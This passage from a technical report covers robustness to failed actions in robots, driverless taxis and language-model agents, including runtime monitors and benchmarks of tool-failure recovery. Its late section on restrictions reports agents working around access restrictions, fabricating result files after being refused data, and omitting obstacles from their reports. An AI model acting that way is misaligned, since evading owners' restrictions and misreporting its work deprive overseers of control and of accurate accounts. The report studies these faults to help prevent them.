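Chrpa and colleagues developed an intermediate approach that doesn't require probabilities. They call a state safe if outside events alone cannot turn it into a dead end. In one of their two test settings, an underwater robot collects samples in an area where passing ships can destroy it. In the other, an agent crosses platforms, some of which shrink and vanish. Only the firm platforms are safe states.

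The program replans only in safe states. It enters an unsafe stretch only if it has a sequence of actions that will reach the next safe state whatever happens on the way. For example, the underwater robot may cross a ship's path if it needs five steps to cross and the ship needs eight to reach the crossing point. If no such sequence exists, the robot waits and looks again.

This program reached the goal in all 100 runs of each of the twelve problems. The two replanning programs succeeded in 47 to 98 runs of each underwater problem and at most 24 runs of each platform problem. A planner that prepared every branch in advance solved only one of the twelve problems within its 30-minute limit, and took more than 16 minutes to solve it.

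The approach requires safe states that are close together and an expert who can specify them. If three shrinking platforms lie in a row, no fixed sequence of actions is certain to get the agent across, and the program can wait forever. A policy with branches could still succeed by stepping onto the first platform, checking the other two and stepping back if they had shrunk too far. Waiting forever is also a failure, but the robot survives and can be retrieved.

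### Monitors that block actions

If developers don't fully trust a system's planner, such as a learned policy, they can place a runtime monitor between the system and its motors or tools to reject actions that break the monitor's rules. Lussier and colleagues describe an early form called a "safety bag", and a request checker that compares each command with the robot's current state and a set of conditions written during development. Their laboratory used this architecture on several robots, including Rackham, a museum tour guide.

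To block actions that lead to states without a way back, a monitor needs to know which states to avoid. A program can calculate them in advance:

1. Mark every state that has no way back to safety.
2. Mark every other state in which each available action might lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds no new states.

The monitor then rejects any action that might lead to a marked state. Step 2 matters because blocking only the last action before a disaster is often too late. On the ledge, the program first marks "fallen", then all three footholds, because the only action at each foothold is a step that might slip. The monitor therefore has to stop the robot at the start, where it can still take the detour.

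A monitor, like the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, can be easier to analyse than the learned system it supervises, but it may miss a danger that its model leaves out, such as the ledge collapsing. It also has to leave at least one acceptable action available, because rejecting every command to a robot in mid-stride will not keep it upright.

If every route carries some risk of a dead end, a monitor that permits no risk will never let the system start. Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet (2016) point out in *Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* that unavoidable dead ends are common when actions may fail or resources are limited. The designer can instead have the planner find the policy most likely to reach the goal, or let the monitor accept actions whose risk is below a stated limit.

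### The ledge with a tether

A tether gives the robot on the ledge a way to recover. Using it raises the cost of a crossing without a slip from 4 to 5. If the robot slips, the tether holds nine times out of ten, and the robot climbs back and finishes the crossing at a total cost of 15. Otherwise it falls, at a total cost of 100 as before.

With a 1% chance of a slip per step, the expected cost is

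0.9606 × 5 + 0.0355 × 15 + 0.0039 × 100 = 5.73.

| Chance of a slip per step | Ledge | Ledge with tether | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.78 | 5.73 | 10 |
| 2% | 11.45 | 6.44 | 10 |

Doubling the chance of a slip adds 3.67 to the cost of the ledge without a tether but only 0.71 with one. For any slip chance p, the expected cost with the tether is

23.5 − 18.5(1 − p)^4,

which reaches 10 when p is 7.6%. Without the tether, the break-even point was 1.6%. At the other end, the tether is worth its extra cost whenever the slip chance is above about 0.3%. Between 0.3% and 7.6%, the tethered ledge is the best of the three options, so the robot does not need to know where in that range the true figure lies. After ten slips in 1,000 steps, the confidence interval ran from about 0.5% to 1.8%, which was too wide to settle the choice between the bare ledge and the detour. With a tether, it is narrow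 enough.

The calculation now includes another uncertain number, the chance that the tether holds, and the estimate of that chance can also be far off. At a slip chance of 2%, the tethered ledge beats the detour as long as the tether holds in at least 36% of slips. Engineers can measure how often the tether holds by dropping weights on it in a workshop, which is cheaper than letting the robot slip on a cliff.

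A tether anchored to the rock above may hold even if the ledge collapses, an outcome missing from the robot's model, but a tether anchored to the ledge would fall with it. A fallback therefore helps only if it still works in the situation that makes it necessary. Two failures of self-driving taxis show how designers can get this wrong.

### The Cruise vehicle that pulled over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over. It stopped, then pulled over towards the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from two investigations that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

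| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The taxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph; its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | The left front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the taxi already pulling over |
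| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a mode that brings the taxi gradually to a halt |
| 8.8 s | The taxi stops for good |

Pulling over was a fallback meant to bring the taxi to a "minimal risk condition" after a collision. This is an industry term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, the risk in that condition need not be the lowest available. Leaving the traffic lane makes sense after a scrape along the side. Staying put also has drawbacks, and the city had already complained about Cruise vehicles that obstructed emergency crews.

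The taxi's software detected the collision but misidentified its type, then chose a fallback without questioning that diagnosis. It had last classified the pedestrian correctly 0.3 seconds before the impact. The diagnosis relied on tracking data from just before the impact, when the taxi's body hid much of her from its laser sensors. The software then treated the absence of a tracked pedestrian as if the road were clear, even though her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout.

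A response should suit all the causes that remain plausible, not just the most likely one. A taxi that stays still after a scrape blocks a lane for some minutes, while one that moves with somebody underneath may kill them. If a designer considers the second mistake 10,000 times as bad as the first, then by the threshold formula the taxi should stay still when there is more than a 0.01% chance that somebody is underneath. The chance is far higher than that if a pedestrian vanishes from the tracking data at the moment of a collision.

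The fallback also let the taxi move without human approval. The taxi waited only about a twentieth of a second before moving, which left remote staff no time to look at the scene. Koopman argues that it should have needed at least their approval to move again. The software limited the harm without diagnosing the problem. When the wheel slipped, it detected only that the taxi was not moving as commanded, and stopped it. Otherwise the taxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

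Exponent found no hardware or software malfunction, so the taxi could have passed a test that only checked whether each part met its specification. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It notified NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that a vehicle might try to pull over after a collision when it should remain stationary.

Cruise's own recovery also went wrong. The remote staff apparently knew about the dragging almost immediately, but the company's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. According to Cruise, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the day after the crash.

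### The Waymo vehicles that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco, and driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the streets and blocked traffic. The outage affected nearly a third of the city, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The taxis' model included dark traffic lights. The software treats a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but it sometimes sends remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go.

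According to Waymo's explanation, quoted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the company's taxis got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the outage caused a sudden rise in requests for confirmation, which created a backlog, and some taxis waited too long for an answer. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that requesting confirmation had worked in smaller outages.

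This fallback depended on few taxis needing help at once. Suppose ten staff can each answer one request a minute, or 600 an hour in total. They can easily handle 300 requests an hour, but if a power cut raises the number to 1,200, the backlog grows by 600 an hour, and a taxi that asks for help after the first hour waits another hour for an answer. Staffing for the average number of requests is safe only if the taxis run into difficulties independently, and a power cut affects all of them at once. In Fortune (2025), Koopman described the event as an "operational management failure" and not, as far as he could tell, a software failure in the cars.

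It also assumed that a stopped taxi does no harm while it waits. Many taxis stopped at a junction can close a road, where one would only be a nuisance. The Stanford commentary notes that some were blocking one another, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. A procedure that handles each vehicle separately does not provide for this.

Getting help also required a working connection. The power cut disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog, so it is unclear how much lost connections contributed. In either case, the power cut that made the taxis need help also made help harder to get.

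During the outage, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the vehicles back to their depots in groups. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company has since begun updating its vehicles with information about regional power cuts, which should let them cross dark junctions more decisively. The update reduces the number of requests in the next power cut, but it would help less in an earthquake that blocked roads and cut off the phone network, when each taxi would need a way to get off the road without asking anyone.

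## How language-model agents handle failed actions

When a language-model agent's tool call fails, the software around the model adds an error message to the conversation. Based on the text so far, the model then repeats the call, changes it, uses another tool or stops. Four studies from 2026 deliberately caused tool failures to test how well this works. One found that failures reduced most agents' performance very little, while the other three found serious weaknesses. Their results differ mainly because their tools failed at different rates and in different ways.

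### Little loss from faults, but different results from run to run

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent handles airline bookings for a simulated customer. In one set of runs, each tool call had a 20% chance of a fault, usually a time-out, a server error or a network failure. Most models were about as accurate with faults as without them, so their fault robustness ratio was near its maximum of 1.

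Many of the same models were more sensitive to wording. When the researchers rewrote the tasks in the style of hurried users, with typos and abbreviations but the same meaning, some models did noticeably worse.

Each agent also attempted every task five times under the same conditions. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

Five successes in five attempts give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the score measures only whether the result repeats. Average consistency was low for all 15 models, including those from 2026, so an agent used for the same job every day may succeed one day and fail the next.

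Random sampling of text explains only part of the variation between runs. Rabanser and colleagues set the model's "temperature" to zero where they could, which makes it always choose the most probable next piece of text, but results still varied. They point to effects such as tiny rounding differences, which depend on what else the server is computing. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on every run, but in a different order.

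### Silent failures and permanent failures

*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) compares four kinds of failure. Its benchmark, ToolMaze, simulates the tools for 400 tasks, such as looking up a share price, converting it to euros and sending the result. Nine models attempted each task without failures and then with each kind of failure.

An explicit failure in ToolMaze returns an error such as "Gateway Timeout". A silent failure returns a normal-looking result with impossible content, such as a negative price or a confirmed booking without a booking number. Either kind can be temporary or permanent. A temporary failure affects only the first call, so retrying works. If the failure is permanent, the agent has to find another tool or, where there is none, stop and say so.

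Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of the tasks without failures, the highest rate of the nine models. Its success rates with failures were much lower:

| Failure | Standard prompt | Prompt with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit, temporary | 49.0% | 75.5% |
| Explicit, permanent | 27.0% | 39.5% |
| Silent, temporary | 5.8% | 27.8% |
| Silent, permanent | 6.0% | 25.3% |

The warning tells the agent that tools may fail, that it should check whether results make sense, and that it should stop and report if no tool can complete a step. It removed almost all the loss from temporary explicit failures. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it raised the success rate on temporary silent failures from 6.8% to 43.3%. Both models could evidently recognise many impossible values, but rarely acted on them unless prompted to check.

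Part of the gain comes from permission to stop. On tasks with an explicit permanent failure and no alternative tool, stopping is the correct response. The standard prompt tells the agent to complete every sub-task and doesn't mention failures, so an agent can fail this test by following its instructions too literally. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 9% of cases with the standard prompt and 60% with the warning, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 6% to 21%.

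Even with the warning, silent failures remained much harder to recover from. On average, the nine models recovered from 81% of the temporary explicit failures they met but only 28% of the temporary silent ones. Real silent failures may be harder still, because Zhu and colleagues designed theirs to be detectable by common sense. For example, last year's price in the usual format would be harder to notice than a negative price.

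### Retrying, switching and stopping

Random faults can misrepresent how well an agent recovers. A fault may disappear on the next call whatever the agent does, so an agent that blindly repeats every call can look robust. Another agent may sensibly switch tools and run into a second random fault. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026) avoids this problem by fixing in advance which kind of recovery can work.

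| Scenario | What the researchers block for the whole task | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| The original way works | Nothing | Retry after a fault |
| A switch is necessary | One of several ways to do the same job | Use another way |
| The task is impossible | Every way to complete the task | Stop and hand the task to a person |

Each call to an unblocked tool still has a 40% chance of a random fault, with at most five such faults per task and at most two in a row on the same tool. Six of the nine fault types are explicit and three are silent. The researchers used the impossible tasks only in training, because the benchmarks they built on award no points for stopping correctly. Benchmark scores therefore measure how well agents retry and switch, but not whether they stop when they should.

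In tests of seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on ten groups of tasks, faults lowered the success rate in 69 of the 70 combinations, by between 1.8 and 46.7 percentage points. Qwen3-4B, a small model, had the largest drop, from 71.9% to 25.2% on a group of retail tasks. MiniMax-M2.5 fell from 91.2% to 71.1% on telecom tasks. The one improvement was three extra successes in a group of 50 tasks, which could easily be due to chance, as could some of the smallest declines.

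Chen and colleagues then tried to improve Qwen3-4B in two ways. The first was a "tool memory", a text added to the model's prompt. It lists which tools can replace one another, gives rules for retrying, checking and asking for help, and estimates how often earlier runs recovered from each error with each tool. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model practised with faults and received rewards for completing tasks. On 402 retail tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, the success rates were:

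| Version of Qwen3-4B | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% |
| With tool memory | 65.3% | 36.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 64.5% | 26.4% |
| Both | 63.9% | 40.8% |

Most of the memory's benefit came from its rules and list of replacements rather than its record of past recoveries. On a larger set of 1,339 tasks, where the original model scored 23.2% with faults, the recovery estimates alone raised the score to 24.9%. The rules and replacements, with uninformative estimates, raised it to 33.7%. When the program also updated those estimates after every task, the score reached 40.8%. The updates relied on feedback from the benchmark about whether the run had recovered, which an agent in real use often doesn't get.

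Reinforcement learning helped only when combined with practice in recovery. A standard version, without the memory, left the score with faults almost unchanged at 23.0%. The size of the full method's gain is uncertain because it comes from one training run per model.

The remedies also worked on different failures. The memory added 18 to 25 points on tasks with time-outs, rate limits, server errors and malformed responses, where the agent can use the error message to choose which rule to apply. On tasks with factually wrong results, where there is no error message for the agent to use, the memory lowered the score by 4.6 points, while adding reinforcement learning raised it by 10.5.

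### Why one study found almost no loss

The probability of 0.2 in the first study overstates how often agents met a fault. According to the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues published, the test software itself makes up to three attempts to recover before the agent sees anything. These succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so the share of calls that visibly fail is

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1%.

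If the agent repeats a failed call, the software makes a new random draw, so the second call works about 98% of the time. Truncated results are the fault type most likely to look normal. They make up 5% of the faults, or about one call in a thousand.

| Study | How often agents meet a fault | Silent failures | Permanent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | About 2% of calls | Very rare | None |
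| Zhu and colleagues | At a chosen point in each task | Half of the failure conditions | Half of the failure conditions |
| Chen and colleagues | 40% of calls, up to a limit | Three of nine fault types | Where a switch is necessary |

Chen and colleagues also varied the fault rate. The original Qwen3-4B completed about 64% of tasks without faults, 53.2% when 5% of calls were faulty, 49.0% at 10%, 35.3% at 20% and 21.6% at 40%. A 5% rate lowered completion by about 11 points, so if the loss shrinks in proportion to the fault rate, a 2% rate would lower it by only four or five points, even for this small model. A low rate of visible faults could therefore account for most of the near-perfect scores in the first study.

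Differences between the models explain less. Both of the first two studies tested GPT-5.5. On ToolMaze, with the standard prompt, its success rate fell from 70% without failures to an average of 31% across the four kinds of failure.

The studies also seem to disagree about silent failures, which are the most damaging kind on ToolMaze. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the original Qwen3-4B completed 33.8% of tasks when tools returned factually wrong results, but only 12.4% when they timed out and 6.2% when they returned server errors. This is probably because the tests work differently. In the retail tasks, an explicit fault prevents the action, while a silent one lets the action take effect and changes only what the agent reads afterwards. Benchmarks of this type judge success mainly by the final state of a database, which may be correct even if the agent has told the customer the wrong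 price. ToolMaze instead requires the agent to repeat or replace the corrupted call.

### The same error in a different place

An agent's response to a failed action depends on both what went wrong and how the error reaches it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* with 13 open-weight models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used three kinds of error: a temporary one, after which the agent should repeat the call; a fixable one, which names the value to change; and a refusal, after which the agent should stop and tell the user.

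Software normally puts the error in the tool's reply. With this arrangement, Qwen3-8B always stopped after a refusal, but it repeated the call after a temporary error in none of 60 conversations. When the failed call and its reply were deleted and the same error text was put in a note at the end of the user's request, the model repeated the call after a temporary error in all 60, but stopped after only 60% of refusals. Llama-3.1-8B had the opposite weakness under the normal arrangement. It repeated the call after 98% of temporary errors, but stopped after only 2% of refusals.

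That experiment moved the error and removed the failed call at the same time, so a second experiment tested the two changes separately, using the same note each time with one sentence of advice. When the researchers left the conversation unchanged, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of refusals. It stopped only 2% of the time when the note replaced the failed call and appeared at the end of the original request, but every time when the failed call stayed and the note followed in a new message. When the note came in a new message, deleting the failed call made an average difference of less than four points across models. The Llama models' behavior therefore depended mostly on whether the note opened a new turn in the conversation.

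For models other than Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, the average difference between putting the note at the end of the request and putting it in a new message was at most 0.2 points. Very small models may need the opposite treatment. Gumaan's *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), as summarised by Woo and colleagues, reports that models with at most 1.7 billion parameters had a 54% probability of repeating a failed call when a record of it was kept, up from 6% without the record. A developer who changes the model behind an agent should therefore retest how the agent handles errors.

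Woo and colleagues built the new-message arrangement into software that runs language models and tested it on part of ToolMaze. When failures were temporary and explicit, the success rate rose from 2.7% to 28.3% for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and from 45% to 55% for two larger ones. The arrangement had no measurable effect on another benchmark, which judged the final state after a long task.

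The software has to infer the type of error from its text, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors. A program that was given the type of every error did 17 to 19 points better. Toolmakers could supply the type by marking each error as temporary, fixable or final. They would also need to mark which calls are safe to repeat.

### Does greater capability bring robustness?

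On some tasks, larger models lose much less when tools fail. The retail tasks on which Qwen3-4B dropped most are a good test, because four Qwen3 models scored similarly on them without faults, between 67% and 73%. With faults, the 4-billion-parameter model kept 35% of its score, the 8-billion model 63%, the 32-billion model 70% and the 235-billion model 81%. But on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, the smallest model kept 43% of its score and the largest 44%. Chen and colleagues caution that the models differ in more than size.

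Zhu and colleagues compared size with performance across six open-weight models. For each tenfold increase in parameters, success without failures rose by 17.85 points, while the share of failures that the agent recovered from rose by 4.88 points. Success without failures therefore improved 3.66 times as fast as recovery. This ratio is rough because the six models come from four families that also differ in training.

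Capability made more difference once the prompt warned of failures. On temporary silent failures with the standard prompt, Qwen3.5-35B succeeded in 6.3% of tasks, about as often as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The warning raised its score by only 1.3 points, compared with 22 for Claude and 36.5 for Gemini. The stronger models were better able to notice errors, but this did not show in their scores with the standard prompt.

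Agents' consistency has improved less clearly from one generation to the next than their stated confidence and their compliance with rules. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often repeated their results at least as reliably as larger ones. They suggest that a model with more ways to solve a task varies more between runs.

A test closer to the example of the robot on the ledge also produced mixed results. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (February 2026) tested five models in a grid game. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only nearby squares, and what it sees is sometimes wrong. Its moves initially fail up to 10% of the time, and the rules change during play.

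| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with grid size, and that weaker models sometimes win. With 50 games per size, however, each score has a standard error of up to about 7 points, so chance could explain most of these changes, though not the gap between Qwen3 and the others. Some minimum capability is clearly necessary, but even the best model won only half of its games on the smallest grid.

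These scores will soon be out of date. The newest commercial model in the five studies is Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May 2026, and later models may do better. The results suggest that greater capability helps most with brief, explicit failures, and that developers have to ask separately for checking and stopping.

### Voting over small steps

An agent's own randomness can also cause failures, even when every tool works. One remedy is to make each decision several times and take a vote. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tested this in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), using the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1).

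The system made a separate request to a language model for every move. It gave the model the current position and the strategy, and asked only for the next move and the resulting position. It repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other, discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted. It completed the whole puzzle without a mistake, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini.

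A short calculation shows why voting is so effective. Suppose each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. If voting stops when one answer leads by k votes, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

If each vote is correct 99% of the time (p = 99%) and the winning answer needs a lead of three votes (k = 3), voting picks the wrong answer about once in a million steps. A 100-step task would then succeed 99.99% of the time, compared with 37% without voting. A million-step puzzle would succeed only about 34% of the time, but requiring a lead of four votes would raise this to 99%.

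Voting works only if the right answer is the most common one. In experiments by Woo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B never repeated a call after a temporary error when the error appeared in the tool's reply and the model always generated the most probable next token. Most random samples from that model would probably contain the same mistake, so a vote would select it. Using several different models helps less than the formula implies because, as Rabanser and colleagues note, models often share training data and fail in the same way.

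The puzzle also has a known strategy and no randomness outside the agent, since a disc always lands on the peg the agent chose. On the ledge, voting could keep the robot from choosing the wrong foothold, but each step would still have a 1% chance of a slip. If a web service returns last year's price, all the voters read the same wrong figure. Voting can therefore remove most of an agent's own randomness on tasks that divide into small steps with one right answer each, but it does not make the tools more reliable.

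### When the obstacle is a restriction

An agent that is good at working around failures can also work around deliberate restrictions, because both appear to it as failed calls. The user probably still wants the agent to get through after a time-out, but an "access forbidden" error means the system's owner has decided that it should not.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

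Tests of recovery can reward this behaviour. ToolMaze's permanent errors include "Access Forbidden", "Account Suspended" and "Unavailable For Legal Reasons" alongside "Tool Not Found". If another tool can do the same job, the agent must switch to it to succeed. This is harmless in the benchmark, where the agent has permission to use every tool. But a developer who trained an agent to maximise its score would teach it to work around a suspended account in the same way as a missing tool. Chen and colleagues warn that training for persistence could make agents retry excessively against real services, and their own training gives no reward for stopping correctly. A safer score would count switching tools after a fault as a success, but count switching after a refusal as a violation unless somebody had authorised the alternative.

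Some agents respond to a restriction by making up results instead of getting around it or reporting it. Woo and colleagues gave a coding agent six tasks that needed data from a service they had set to refuse access. They ran the agent once per task with each of two Qwen3 models. It reported the problem in 67% of runs with the smaller model and 50% with the larger one. In 33% and 50% of runs, respectively, it wrote a file of results, which it must have made up because it had received no data. When they added a one-sentence note after the error advising it to stop and tell the user, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing, though 12 runs is a small sample.

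OpenAI reported a milder version of this fault in newer models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Such omissions hide failures the agent encountered from the person who relies on the result. OpenAI says that instructions added to its coding agent substantially reduce them.

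## Testing robustness to unexpected outcomes

Testing a system by running it many times and counting the failures works for failures that happen once in a hundred runs, but not for those that happen once in a million. Engineers therefore also cause failures deliberately, search for them in simulators and calculate their probability from a model.

### What repeated trials can show

Suppose a robot takes n test steps on the ledge without slipping. If its true chance of a slip is p per step, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants 95% confidence can rule out every value of p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest value that remains is

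p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996, rounded up. After 100 steps without a slip, the tester can conclude that the chance of a slip is below about 3%, and after 1,000 steps, below about 0.3%.

The ledge is better than the detour only if the slip chance is below 1.6%, and showing that a robot meets this limit takes 186 steps without a slip. A robot with a 1% slip chance is good enough for the ledge, but it has only a 15% chance (0.99^186) of completing 186 steps without slipping. The test therefore rejects most robots it should accept. A longer test that permits some slips rejects fewer of them. If the test lasts 2,400 steps and permits up to 28 slips, a robot with a 1% slip chance passes 82% of the time, while one with a 1.6% slip chance passes less than 5% of the time. The drawback is that even the better robot will slip about 24 times during the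 test.

With the tether, the break-even slip chance is just under 7.6%, so the test requires only 39 steps without a slip, and the robot with a 1% slip chance passes 68% of the time. A good fallback makes a system easier to test as well as safer. However, the 7.6% limit assumes that the tether holds nine times out of ten, so the tether needs a test too. By the same formula, 29 drops without a failure show that it fails less than 10% of the time. A tether that fails 1% of the time passes this test 75% of the time. If the tester has 95% confidence in each result, the confidence that both are right may be as low as 90%.

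These figures depend on the steps being independent and the test resembling real use. If one stone in a hundred is loose, crossing the same four stones 47 times tests four stones, not 188. Trials on dry rock also provide no evidence of how the robot will perform in rain. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers have to draw their cases at random from the conditions of real use, in proportion to how often those conditions occur, and need a reliable way to recognise a failure. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) in the United States concludes that normal testing cannot cover every situation in which an autonomous system might have to make a decision.

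Trials would take far too long to verify the strictest targets. To show with 95% confidence that an aircraft has fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, testers would need three billion hours without one. That would take one aircraft about 342,000 years, or a thousand aircraft 342 years, flying day and night. Bloomfield and Rushby give a rule of thumb that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, it has about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing.

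### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then in k runs

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and P(all succeed) = p^k.

With p = 90% and k = 5, the agent has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 59% chance of succeeding every time. The higher figure matters when somebody can check the results and discard the bad ones, as with a mathematical proof, and the lower one matters when every run has consequences, as when an agent issues refunds.

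Two agents with the same average success rate can differ widely in how often they complete a task at least once, or every time, over repeated runs. Suppose one agent always completes half of its tasks and never the others, while another has a 50% chance of completing each task on any run. Both average 50%. Over five runs of each task, the consistent agent completes 50% of tasks at least once and 50% every time, while the inconsistent agent completes 97% at least once and 3% every time. A developer can use the consistent agent for the tasks it can do, but would have to check everything the inconsistent one does. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all k runs of a task succeed, and counting a run as a success only if it leaves stored data in the correct state and has no harmful side effects.

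Testers can estimate the chance of three successes in a row from a modest number of runs. If eight of ten runs succeed, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate is 47%. Cubing the 80% success rate gives 51%, but this shortcut overestimates the chance on average.

### Fault injection

In fault injection, testers cause failures deliberately instead of waiting for them:

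1. Record a normal run.
2. Choose a fault, and decide where it occurs and how long it lasts.
3. Repeat the run with the fault.
4. Check whether the system noticed, how it responded and what state it left behind.

Purely random faults make luck look like good recovery. Suppose each tool call fails 20% of the time, independently. An agent that blindly tries the same tool up to three times fails in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases, and so does an agent that tries up to three different tools. If the tester instead disables the original tool for the whole task, the agent that retries always fails, while the agent that switches fails in 0.2² = 4% of cases. BENCH2ROBUST blocks tools this way for the same reason.

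Fault injection can also start inside a system. In *Robustness Inside Out Testing*, Katz, Zizyte and colleagues send unusual values, such as −1, to one software component until it crashes. Their tools then reduce the recorded messages to those relevant to the crash, derive a rule for which values cause it, and search for inputs from outside the robot that would produce such values.

They tried this on Husky, a wheeled robot, and reduced a few thousand messages to one. The navigation component crashed when the product of two numbers in that message was negative or very large. Sending the robot to certain valid destinations in a narrow strip of the map caused the crash. A tester choosing destinations at random would need about 60,000 tests for a 90% chance of hitting the strip. However, the crash could not have happened in the original software, because the researchers had modified it to use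 the input that contained the fault.

A fault-injection test measures how a system responds to a fault, but not how often the fault occurs. If an agent completes 95% of tasks without a fault and 50% with one, its overall success rate is 94.1% when faults affect 2% of tasks and 86% when they affect 20%. The tester has to get the fault rate from records of real use. In the NASA presentation *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, Lipkis and Agogino (2023) similarly warn that probabilities may be misleading when testers speed up the process that causes failures.

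### Searching for likely failures

Testers can also have a program search for failures. In the method of *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), a learning program controls the disturbances in a simulator, such as wind or the movements of other vehicles, and tries to make the system fail. Because almost any system fails under absurd enough disturbances, the program looks for the most likely series of disturbances that ends in a failure. It maximises

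p(x₀ | s₀) · p(x₁ | s₁) · … · p(x_T | s_T),

where x_t is the disturbance at time t and s_t is the state of the simulation. The search uses reinforcement learning. At each step, the program receives a reward of log p(x_t | s_t), which is closer to zero for likelier disturbances. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a penalty equal to the "miss distance", such as the smallest gap between two aircraft. This penalty helps it to learn from near misses.

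Suppose one violent gust, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, would blow a robot off the ledge, and so would two moderate gusts in a row, each with a probability of 1 in 50. The log-probabilities are −9.2 for the violent gust and −7.8 for the two moderate ones, so the search ranks the moderate gusts higher. A tester who tried one gust at a time might never find this combination. Another version of the method runs two systems side by side and searches for failures that affect only one of them, which can reveal whether an update has introduced new faults.

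*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) applied adaptive stress testing to a ship's collision-avoidance system. A program steered two other ships by choosing up to five intermediate waypoints for each. It was rewarded for interception courses and penalised for abrupt changes of direction, a rough proxy for how unlikely a manoeuvre was. It caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. Other ships do not normally try to collide, so this figure does not estimate the chance of a collision at sea, and it may include collisions that no system could have avoided.

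The researchers then changed the system so that it turned to port instead of starboard to avoid a collision. The same program now caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 situations. After further training on both versions, it caused 55 with the changed system. A tester who had stopped after the first result might have concluded that the change made the ship much safer, when most of the drop came from using a search program trained on the old system. Sitorus and colleagues also note that their method is not guaranteed to find a failure in every situation.

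A failure found this way may also be an artefact of the simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) repeats tests in three simulators and counts a failure as valid only if it occurs in all three. This makes an artefact less likely, but the simulators may share a mistake, and a real failure may appear in only one of them.

### Estimating the probability of rare failures

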